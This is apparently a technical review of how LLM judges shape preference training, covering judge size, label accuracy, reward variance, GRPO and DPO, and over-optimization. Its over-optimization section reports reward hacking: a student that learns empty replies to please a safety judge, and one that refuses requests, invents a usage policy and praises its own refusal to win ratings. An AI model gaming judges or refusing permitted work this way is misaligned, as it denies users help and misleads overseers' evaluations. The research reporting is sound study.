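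A judge's agreement with people still matters somewhat. In another test on summaries, Lee and colleagues kept the large judge and changed only its prompt. The better prompt raised its agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%, and the student trained on those labels had a significantly higher win rate. It's odd that 2 points of agreement made a detectable difference here when 15 points made none in the comparison of judge sizes. Lee and colleagues warn that two students are too few for a firm conclusion.

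### Small judges trained for the job

Tao and Li used a much smaller judge in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*. They started with 100,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, in which crowdworkers had marked the better reply, and split them into halves. The labels of the first half trained the judge, through SFT and then DPO. For the second half they hid the human labels and let the judge supply new ones. It scored each reply by

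$$r_w(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_w^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_w$ is the judge after DPO and $\pi_w^{\text{SFT}}$ is the same model before it. In each pair, the reply whose probability had risen more (or fallen less) during DPO counted as chosen.

The student was OPT-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from Meta. It was trained with SFT on the chosen replies, then with DPO on the pairs. A separate reward model, built on Mistral 7B, graded its answers to new prompts, and the average grade is the student's "gold reward". Before SFT and DPO, its gold reward was about 2.2.

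| Source of the labels | Training on human labels from this dataset | Student's gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M | Yes | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | Yes | 4.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | 4.91 |
| GPT-4 | No, only a prompt | 4.52 |

Tao and Li conclude that the judge's size has little effect. That is a fair reading of the results for the three trained judges, since Llama 3 8B has 64 times as many parameters as OPT-125M and raised the gold reward by only 0.07. GPT-4 is much larger than the other judges, but it also had none of their 50,000 human labels, so comparing it with them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Tao and Li recognize this when they credit the small judge's success to its training for the task. The table is evidence that training on human labels from the same dataset can make up for a large difference in size. It doesn't show that a small judge with only a prompt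 would do as well as GPT-4, and a model as weak as OPT-125M probably couldn't follow the prompt at all.

The gaps are also small compared with the noise. OPT-125M, GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160M are nearly the same size, but their students scored 4.84, 4.55 and 4.87, which covers most of the range in the table. Across five other random splits of the data, students of OPT-125M averaged 4.81, with a reported variance of 0.12. If that figure is a variance, the standard deviation is 0.35 and none of the gaps in the table stands out from the noise. If it is a standard deviation, only the gap between Llama 3 and GPT-4 does. Keeping OPT-125M as the judge but using a 13-billion-parameter version of OPT as the student raised the gold reward to 6.91.

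A further experiment suggests that this setup would hide most differences between judges. OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of the pairs. Tao and Li trained one student on only the other pairs, so every label contradicted the human one. It scored 4.01, improving more than two thirds as much as with the full set. They explain this by arguing that the human labels were often wrong, since the gold reward model agreed with OPT-125M on 44.3% of the disputed pairs. But it agreed with the human labels on the rest, and the replies that OPT-125M chose scored 0.36 lower on average than those it rejected.

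Much of the improvement probably came from SFT. A base model learns how an assistant talks from almost any reply in the dataset, whether or not the judge prefers it. When Tao and Li skipped SFT, the score of the student trained on OPT-125M's labels fell from 4.84 to 3.83. If SFT produces most of the improvement regardless of the labels, the choice of judge can affect only the rest.

The small judge, OPT-125M, went wrong mostly on pairs on which even GPT-4 was less consistent. The two replies in these pairs were nearly equal, so a wrong label does little damage. Where OPT-125M and the people agreed, the chosen reply's gold reward was 2.27 higher than the rejected one's. In the disputed pairs, the gap was much smaller. Tao and Li also asked GPT-4 to judge samples of both kinds ten times per pair. On average, its most frequent answer came up 84% of the time for the agreed pairs and 66% for the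 disputed ones, where 50% would mean an even split.

### Agreement with people is not the same as good teaching

Training on human labels can lift a small judge above much larger models on newer tasks as well. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, tested judges on where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer. In each comparison the answer and the advertisement were the same, and only the position of the advertisement differed. People chose one version or declared a tie on six criteria, among them how helpful the content remained and how trustworthy the result felt. The judges had to predict those choices:

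| Judge | Accuracy when the ad carried a "Sponsored" label | Accuracy without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Eight prompted frontier models, worst to best | 44.0–48.1% | 46.2–50.3% |
| Qwen3 8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 8B after DPO on human choices | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The eight frontier models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the most consistent of them gave conflicting verdicts on 24% of the comparisons when the order of the two versions was reversed. A majority vote of all eight still scored below the tuned Qwen model.

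Ai and colleagues did not train a student on any of these labels, so they measured only agreement with people. The summarization results show that agreement can differ greatly from the effect on a student. Whether better agreement would improve a student depends on the kind of error it removes. Random inconsistency would partly average out over a large dataset, but the preference for putting the advertisement at the end, which nearly all the frontier models shared, would not. For labeled advertisements, with scores for the four possible positions adding up to 1, people gave the end position 0.364 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 0.846. A student trained on labels like Claude's would probably learn to put advertisements last much more consistently than people want.

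### When the judge only sets the strength of a label

A teacher can also influence preference training without deciding which answer wins. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, kept the existing labels of UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, and asked a model how much each pair should count. For each of 59,960 pairs, the annotator model estimated the size of the difference between the two answers, $m_i$, and its confidence that the label was right, $c_i$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The product set a separate $\beta$ for each pair in the DPO loss:

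$$\beta_i = 0.03+0.27\,m_i c_i$$

If one answer contains a dangerous error, the annotator might rate the difference at 0.9 and its confidence at 0.8, which gives a $\beta$ of 0.22. A debatable difference in style, rated 0.2 with a confidence of 0.5, gives a $\beta$ of 0.06. A larger $\beta$ makes the pair's initial effect on the student stronger, but the effect also fades sooner once the student ranks the pair correctly.

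Three annotators did this job for four students. The table gives each student's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. The last two columns are controls without an annotator. One drew each $\beta_i$ at random, and the other used ordinary DPO with the best of three fixed values of $\beta$.

| Student | Qwen-Max | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Random $\beta_i$ | Fixed $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
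| Qwen3 4B | 6.50 | 7.55 | 6.81 | 6.02 | 7.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.15 | 41.06 | 41.47 | 39.35 | 41.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.14 | 29.94 | 31.23 | – | 32.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.13 | 33.11 | 33.04 | 32.02 | 34.80 |

The safest reading is that the experiment found no difference between the annotators. A different annotator came first for each of the first three students, and for Llama 3.1 they were practically level. He and colleagues take this variation as a reason to combine several annotators, but no gap between annotators exceeds 1.3 points, which is within the sampling error of an 805-prompt benchmark. Each annotator's figure is also the best of three prompts, picked by the same benchmark score that the table reports. The experiment was unlikely to find a large difference in any case, because an annotator could weaken a wrong label but not reverse it.

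### Judges that the student learns to fool

All the comparisons with DPO so far used a fixed set of answers. In online DPO, the student writes new answers throughout training and the judge labels them. If the judge overrates some of these answers, training can lead the student to produce more like them.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used six judges to train small students this way. Three were reward models: a weak one based on DeBERTa, an older language model; a strong one called Skywork, with 8 billion parameters; and Beaver, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for safety. The others were GPT-5 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The paper mainly tests whether clever selection of training pairs beats random selection, and the figures here come from the random-selection runs.

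The judge that trained each student also graded it against its SFT starting point. Win rates from different judges therefore can't be compared, as with any evaluator that was also involved in training. Oh and colleagues also measured the change in each student's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of reasoning and common sense. These changes can be compared across judges. The table gives them in percentage points, as the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

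| Student | Weak judge, harmlessness | Strong judge, harmlessness | Weak judge, instruction-following | Strong judge, instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −11.5 ± 16.0 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 1.1 ± 0.6 | −10.4 ± 17.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −5.3 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 0.1 | 0.9 ± 0.5 | −9.4 ± 15.8 |
| Gemma 2B | −12.4 ± 14.1 | 0.3 ± 0.6 | 1.2 ± 0.7 | −9.6 ± 17.1 |

Training with the weak judge damaged harmlessness, as one would expect. One student, asked what naphthalene does, replied with a remark about a rigged election. But the weak judge looked like the better teacher by the judges' own grades. It rated its Qwen3 student better than the model before training 98% of the time, even though the student's benchmark accuracy fell by 5 points. The strong judge rated its own Qwen3 student better only 61% of the time, while that student's accuracy rose slightly.

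On instruction-following the pattern reversed, and the strong judge's students lost about 10 points on average. The large standard deviations suggest that the strong judge worked well most of the time but occasionally failed badly. For example, a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 17 across three runs would result if two runs lost nothing and the third lost about 30 points. Oh and colleagues focus on the weak judge's failures, but their results also show that a judge can be safe on one kind of prompt and harmful on another.

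A harmlessness run with Beaver, the judge trained for safety, shows how such a failure develops. The student, Gemma 2B, began with replies of about 206 characters. After 200 training steps, 10 of 16 sampled replies were empty, and by step 500 all 16 were. Meanwhile, the student's win rate according to Beaver had risen above 70%. An empty reply can't do any harm, so a judge that mostly rewards safety may well score it above a real answer.

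No student trained with a GPT-5 judge collapsed, but Oh and colleagues also used a learning rate five times lower with those judges. A lower learning rate can itself prevent collapse, so the judges' strength may not be the reason. Win rates didn't rise consistently with the size of the GPT-5 judge. Qwen2.5 7B beat its starting point 53.4% of the time with GPT-5 nano as both judge and evaluator, 58.1% with GPT-5 mini, and 54.7% with GPT-5. All three ran with minimal reasoning, so these results don't show whether a judge trains students better when it reasons at length before its verdict.

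### Where judge strength matters

The quality of the labels matters most when the better answer is hard to recognize. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes pairs in which the worse answer looks better. On these pairs, the judges' verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. Their median accuracy on the benchmark's easy pairs was 89%.

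The judges' activations contained more information than their verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a judge's activations as input, on pairs of answers with human labels. It picked the right answer 84.6% of the time without any change to the judge. Some of that accuracy came from simple cues, since the shorter answer is usually right in these pairs. With length and eight other surface features removed, the probe was still right 68.6% of the time.

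They then labeled a single pool of answer pairs in three ways, using one judge's verdicts, a probe of the same judge's activations, and the benchmark's own labels. They trained copies of a small student with DPO on each set. This isolates the effect of label accuracy better than comparing large and small judges does, because the judge, the answers and the student stay the same. The table shows how often each student ranked new pairs correctly when a 7-billion-parameter model was the judge.

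| Source of pairs | Student | Judge's verdicts | Probe of the same judge | Benchmark's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 1.5B | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar | 3B | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1.5B | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 3B | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

On LLMBar, the judge's verdicts were right only 53% of the time, and the smaller student learned nothing useful from them. Better labels from the same judge raised that student's accuracy by 32 points. On RewardBench 2, another set of preference pairs, the students did well when trained on the verdicts, so better labels helped little.

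Two caveats apply to the large effect on LLMBar. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested whether the students could rank answers, not whether they wrote better ones. Also, always picking the shorter answer scores 79.9% on LLMBar, about the same as the probe's students, so those students may have learned little more than to pick short answers.

Still, the extra-small PaLM 2 judge agreed with people 62.7% of the time, and its student did almost as well as the large judge's. The verdicts used to train the students on LLMBar were only about 10 points less accurate, at 53%, but judges on that benchmark tend to favour answers that are longer or look more polished, and errors in the same direction don't average out. A developer choosing a judge should therefore consider what its errors have in common as well as how many it makes.

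A biased judge doesn't always need replacing, because a probe, a better prompt or some training on human labels can recover what its verdicts miss. This works only if the judge can tell the answers apart, which judges seem unable to do on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult pairs in areas such as mathematics and coding. Their verdicts were right 51.6% of the time on average, and a probe of the activations reached only 54.0%. This fits what Roytburg and colleagues found about evaluators that can't solve the problem themselves. Such tasks need a more capable judge or an independent way to check the answers, although none of these studies trained a student on JudgeBench labels to measure the benefit.

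These experiments may understate how much judge strength matters for the most capable students. The OPT, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral students had at most 13 billion parameters, and many of the training pairs contained one clearly better reply, which even a weak judge can identify. A stronger student makes fewer obvious mistakes, so more of its pairs will look like the ones that OPT-125M got wrong and GPT-4 couldn't settle. A stronger judge will still add little if the remaining differences are only matters of taste, but if they are subtle errors of fact or reasoning, a weak judge will miss them and the student can't learn from them.

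## Why can a more accurate judge train a student less well?

A judge can rank every pair of answers correctly and still improve a student more slowly than a judge that makes mistakes. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) for reinforcement learning with a reward model as the judge. The size of each training step depends on how far apart the scores are, not just on their order. If a judge gives nearly the same score to every answer the student is likely to write, the student learns very little, even if the judge ranks those answers perfectly.

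### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin and colleagues compare each judge with a ground-truth reward, which stands for the quality the developer actually wants. A judge's accuracy is the share of answer pairs that it puts in the same order as the ground truth. Its reward variance is the spread of its scores over the answers that the student is likely to give to one prompt:

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

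To estimate the variance of a judge's scores, a researcher would draw two answers from the student, square the difference between their scores, average over many draws and halve the result. Variance measures how far apart the scores are, whether or not the judge ranks the answers correctly. Accuracy depends only on the ranking. Variance also depends on the student, because an answer that the student almost never writes barely affects it.

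Here is an invented example with three possible answers:

| Answer | Student's probability | True quality | Judge A's score | Judge B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.49 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Middling | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| Best | 0.02 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.9 |

Judge A ranks all three pairs correctly, but its variance is only about 0.005. Judge B puts the middling answer above the best one, and its variance is about 0.25.

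Suppose the student has one adjustable number $\theta_i$ for each answer, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Without a KL penalty, a step of policy-gradient training changes each number by

$$\Delta\theta_i=\eta\,\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi_i$ the answer's probability, $r_i$ its score and $\bar r$ the student's average score. With $\eta=1$, the first update gives:

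| | Start | After judge A's update | After judge B's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the worst answer | 49.0% | 48.9% | 37.2% |
| Probability of the middling answer | 49.0% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| Probability of the best answer | 2.00% | 2.03% | 1.97% |
| Average true quality | 0.265 | 0.266 | 0.324 |

Judge B's update improves the student about 70 times as much as Judge A's. Judge A's average score is 0.515, and both common answers score within 0.015 of it, so their probabilities barely change. The best answer scores far above the average, but the formula multiplies that difference by the answer's probability, which is only 0.02, so the update is small there too.

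Judge B's advantage doesn't last, because its student settles on the middling answer, with a quality of 0.5, while judge A's student slowly moves towards the best one. If both students take steps of the same size, judge A's student takes the lead after roughly 70 steps. So which judge is better depends on how long the developer trains the student.

### What the theorem proves

The first theorem puts a lower limit on the time $t_\gamma$ that the student needs to raise its average reward by an amount $\gamma$:

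$$t_\gamma\ \ge\ C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The variance is measured on the starting student's answers and averaged over the training prompts. $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. This minimum applies to improving the true quality as well as the judge's score. It is only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

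Low variance makes the gradient small, as in the example, but training could still start slowly and then suddenly accelerate. Razin and colleagues rule this out in their proof by showing that the higher derivatives also shrink with the variance, which keeps the gradient from growing quickly.

This theorem covers any language model that chooses its next token with a softmax, but it assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate judges also assumes that each complete answer has its own adjustable number, as in the example, so the student can't generalize from one answer to a similar one. Then, for any starting student, there is a perfectly accurate judge that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it quickly. The fast judge scores one excellent answer far above the rest and puts nearly every other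 pair of answers in the wrong order.

This proves that such judges exist, but not that accurate judges usually teach badly. Razin and colleagues stress that at almost any level of accuracy, some judges work well and others don't.

### How well did variance predict the results?

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with a public reward model called ArmoRM as the ground truth. They trained five judges on ArmoRM's labels and varied how many of the training pairs came from the student. A sixth judge had perfect accuracy but low variance. They trained the student with RLOO, an algorithm that resembles GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

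All the judges' scores were first put on a common scale, using 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. On this scale, reward variance is in effect the share of a judge's score variation that lies between answers to the same prompt. ArmoRM's was 0.256, so about three quarters of its variation was between prompts, which doesn't help a student choose between answers. The judge trained entirely on the student's own answers reached 0.630, although it ranked only 66% of the student's answer pairs correctly.

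The student trained by the perfectly accurate, low-variance judge improved more slowly than students trained by less accurate judges. For the first couple of epochs, a judge trained on ArmoRM's labels worked better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect judges and sometimes fell.

Razin and colleagues then correlated the properties of the judges with the rise in true reward after one epoch. They repeated the experiment with a smaller student, with different SFT data and with another ground truth:

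| Setup | Reward variance | Accuracy | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.40 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, SFT on the judges' training data | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.73 |

Variance alone was a strong predictor only in the first setup. Variance and accuracy together predicted well in three of the four setups, which makes sense if a good judge needs both. In the remaining setup, the five trained judges had similar variances, so variance could explain little. Each correlation also uses only about six judges, so one unusual judge can change it a lot.

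Razin and colleagues made the low-variance judge artificially, by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. The judge's student therefore got almost no guidance on those prompts and normal guidance on the rest. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism cleanly, but it doesn't show how often real judges have this problem.

Later work from the same group, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), proves for simplified students that mediocre answers can delay training for an arbitrarily long time, because the student finds them often and they score above the student's average. A judge that wrongly scores such answers low can therefore speed up learning. In the three-answer example, wrongly scoring the middling answer 0 would keep the student from settling on it. Shang and colleagues also built accuracy measures that account for how harmful each error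 is. These usually predicted the trained student's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### No judge is best for every student

Since variance depends on the student, a judge that works well for one student can work poorly for another. Razin and colleagues prove this with two excellent answers to the same prompt and two judges. The first judge gives a high score only to the first answer, and the second only to the second. A student that often writes the first answer learns quickly from the first judge. Learning from the second can take arbitrarily long, because the student almost never writes anything that earns a high score. The result reverses for a student that often writes the second answer, even if both students start with the same average quality.

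The experiment used four public reward models and six students. The table gives the rise in true reward, with each judge's score on RewardBench, a benchmark of judge accuracy, in brackets:

| Student | GRM-Llama 3B (90.9) | GRM-Gemma 2B (88.4) | Tulu 8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma 2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
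| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best judge depends on the student, but the benchmark ranking is still useful. The judge with the highest RewardBench score came first for four of the six students, and the one with the lowest score came last or second to last for all six. The lowest-ranked judge's scores had the highest variance for every student and rose the most during training, but the judge was too inaccurate for this to produce much true improvement.

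*RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that the match between judge and student matters. A judge's accuracy score on the benchmark strongly predicted how well it picked the best of several finished answers. For reinforcement learning, sharing a model lineage with the student was an important factor. A developer should therefore test candidate judges on answers sampled from the student. In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, the judge trained on none of the student's answers was 76% accurate on the dataset's answers but only 59% on the student's.

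### What changes with GRPO and DPO

The argument is weaker for GRPO, which divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, this leaves only the sign of the score difference. Judge A scores the middling answer 0.01 above the worst, but this gap then has the same effect as judge B's gap of 1.0. The first GRPO update raises average quality by about 0.058 with judge A and 0.060 with judge B, so judge A's disadvantage nearly disappears.

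The division can change the direction of learning as well as its speed. In the original update, judge A's scores slightly lowered $\theta$ for the middling answer because it scored below the average. With GRPO they raise it, because the middling answer usually scores higher than the other answer in its group. *GradAlign* (2026) gives a similar three-answer counterexample and shows that the division does not reverse the direction when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

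Dividing by the standard deviation can't help when the scores are identical. If judge A gave both common answers 0.50, all eight answers in a group would get the same score 85% of the time, and the student would learn nothing from that group. Groups of 64, as in *DeepSeekMath*, would reduce that to 27%. For right-or-wrong scores, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that the size of GRPO's update is still proportional to the standard deviation. Low variance therefore remains a problem for GRPO when score differences are rare, but much less so when they are common and small.

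Small differences in scores may also be noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores makes updates disproportionately noisy on prompts where the scores vary little. If judge A scores one answer 0.01 higher only because of incidental wording, GRPO still trains on that difference at full strength. Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, avoids this amplification, but training is again slow when the scores are close.

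Razin and colleagues used GRPO, with two answers per prompt, to repeat part of their comparison of public judges. The best judge for Pythia-1B was again GRM-Gemma 2B, which had the lowest variance of the four. For the SFT version of Llama 3.2 1B, the four judges' results were too close to rank. They didn't repeat the experiment with the doctored judge. GRPO would largely have undone the doctoring, since dividing by each group's standard deviation cancels a factor of 1,000.

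With DPO, how much higher a judge scores one answer than another usually has no effect, because the training data record only which answer won. Judge A would label every pair correctly, while Judge B would mislabel pairs of a middling and a best answer, which make up about 4% of the pairs of different answers that this student would write. Judge A is therefore the better teacher for DPO. It is also better for best-of-N sampling, which only picks the highest-scoring of N finished answers and for which Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal.

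The size of the judge's lead for one response over the other matters if the developer trains on the judge's probabilities, as Bai and colleagues did, because a lead of 0.01 becomes a nearly 50/50 label. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves the related result that, in DPO, prompts with little variation in their preference probabilities can't produce large updates.

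### Training too hard on a judge's score

A judge with widely spread scores changes the student quickly, but the change can be toward answers that the judge overrates. Past a certain point, the judge's scores keep rising while true quality falls. This over-optimization, also called reward hacking, is the main reason accuracy still matters in long training runs.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it at OpenAI. A reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people and labeled pairs of answers. They trained smaller judges on these labels, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and used them to train a student. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

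$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}]}$$

where $d$ measures how far the student has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{init}}$. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the reward is $\beta d^*$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the reward peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of about 7. If $\beta$ is 0.4, the peak is 1.79, at a divergence of about 20.

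Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$, so their students could train for longer and reach a higher peak. This may be one reason the small PaLM 2 judge did nearly as well as the large one, because much of the difference doesn't show up in a run that stops before the peak. In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping early and didn't raise the peak, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, so DPO has the same problem.

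Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a student can safely move if its judge learned from $M$ comparisons. They derived that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. The allowance should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Ignoring constants, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by about 40%. The formula fitted the results well for judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and still fitted when random noise reversed a third of the labels. However, Aouad and colleagues tested it by selecting or reweighting finished answers, not by training a student.

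Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained students with GRPO, using fine-tuned Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters as judges and treating the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as ground truth. When the judges scored without reasoning first, the scores they gave students rose throughout training, while gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same students eventually fell. Judges that reasoned before scoring produced students that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. It rated students trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge above those trained with a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge. The gap between the two kinds of fine-tuned judge was much smaller in how well they agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set.

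But the high ratings were misleading. A Llama 3.1 8B student had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment praising its own refusal. Liu and colleagues discovered this by reading the student's answers. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the evaluator for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where the student won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A second judge that took no part in training isn't enough to detect over-optimization, because the same trick may work on both judges.

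## Does it matter more which model writes the answers?

A judge can only choose between the answers it receives, so the model that writes them limits what a student can learn from the judge's choices. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the student copies the answers, changing the writer can shift the student's win rate by more than ten points. The writer's quality matters less in preference training, because the student can learn from the difference between two answers even when neither is better than its own. The student can also learn traits from that difference that the developer didn't intend to teach.

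### GPT-4 as judge or as writer

Sharma and colleagues asked whether a strong model is more useful for judging a student's answers or for writing answers for the student to copy. They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The prompts came with answers from GPT-3.5, and the team had GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude answer them too. The students started as base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

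Students that trained on feedback first did SFT on a writer's answers to 10% of the prompts. Sharma and colleagues kept this share small because more SFT data barely improved Llama 7B. For each remaining prompt, the judge compared one answer from the writer with one from the student, and the student trained on these preferences with DPO. Other students trained only with SFT, on answers to all the prompts.

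| Writer | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None (SFT only) | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 or Claude | Above the baseline, by more than 10 points of win rate for some students |
| GPT-4 or Claude | None (SFT only) | As good as GPT-3.5's answers plus feedback, or better |
| GPT-4 or Claude | The same model | Little or no better than SFT on that model's answers |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI feedback had mostly been making up for GPT-3.5's weaker answers. Answers may also be cheaper to collect than labels, since a judge has to process the prompt and two complete answers for every label. Sharma and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to human feedback. People often find it easier to recognize detailed, well-informed answers than to write thousands of them, so human feedback may add more to training on human-written answers.

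### Answers the judge never sees

To explain the result, Sharma and colleagues built a toy "bandit" problem, in which a model makes a single choice and receives a reward. There are 100 possible answers, ranked by true quality. The writer's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. They trained one version of the student to imitate 500,000 of the writer's answers. For another, they sampled 500,000 pairs of the student's own answers, labeled them based on their true quality, fitted a reward model to the labels and moved the student to the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, with $\beta=0.1$. Feedback improved the student but left it well below the writer. Imitation produced more varied answers, with higher average quality, than feedback did.

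For example, suppose the student's answers have a standard deviation of 8 percentile points, which puts any answer above the 80th percentile at least five standard deviations above the student's average. A million samples would contain 0.3 such answers on average. The judge would almost never compare one, so there would be no evidence to support the reward model's score for it. A smaller $\beta$ would let the student move further from its starting point, but toward answers whose scores are unsupported.

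The result can reverse if the student's answers vary more. With a standard deviation of 20 points, about 23,000 of the million draws lie above the 80th percentile. The judge can pick these out, so the student can overtake the writer. Repeated rounds should help too, because a student that has reached the 55th percentile produces better answers for the next round of labels.

The toy problem leaves out one feature of the real experiment, where every pair included an answer from the writer. When GPT-4 was both writer and judge, the pairs did contain strong answers, yet the labels still added little. The DPO loss suggests a reason. At the start of training the student and the reference model are identical, so the gradient is

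$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

If GPT-4's answer always wins and the student wrote the losing answer, the second term averages to zero because the student's probabilities sum to one. That leaves only the SFT gradient on GPT-4's answers, so the judge's labels add almost nothing beyond imitation.

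In Sharma and colleagues' runs, this holds exactly only at the start, because the rejected answers stayed fixed while the student changed. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that the near-equivalence continues, apart from a KL penalty, if the student keeps writing new rejected answers and $\beta$ is small. In the paper's test with an 8-billion-parameter student, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 37.6% after this kind of DPO and 35.8% after SFT on the same chosen answers.

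### Problems with the comparison

SFT students matched or beat those trained on the judge's preferences, even though the latter should have had an advantage because the judge was also the evaluator. But preference leakage may have helped the SFT students even more, since they copied the evaluator's own answers. The experiments with Claude don't settle the matter, because Claude was the writer, judge and evaluator.

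The experiments also gave DPO less of a chance than SFT. Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT but used one learning rate and one $\beta$ for DPO with every student, although good DPO settings often don't carry over between models. They collected the labels once, so the judge's feedback never corrected mistakes that appeared later in training. They also cut the prompt and answer to a combined 512 tokens, which leaves little room for the long answers on which a strong judge might be most useful.

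The experiments therefore support the narrower claim that Sharma and colleagues make, which is that a study will overstate what the judging contributes if it starts from a weak writer's answers and then adds a strong judge.

### Learning from two weak writers

Those results suggest using the best available model to write the answers, but *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) comes close to advising the opposite. It proposes that preference training can improve a student even if the chosen answers are no better than the student's own, as long as they are better than the rejected ones. The paper calls this difference in quality the delta.

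A small experiment isolates this effect. Llama 3.2 3B initially used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered that to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and using pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing. The model trained with DPO learned the direction of the difference between paired answers and went far beyond any example in the data.

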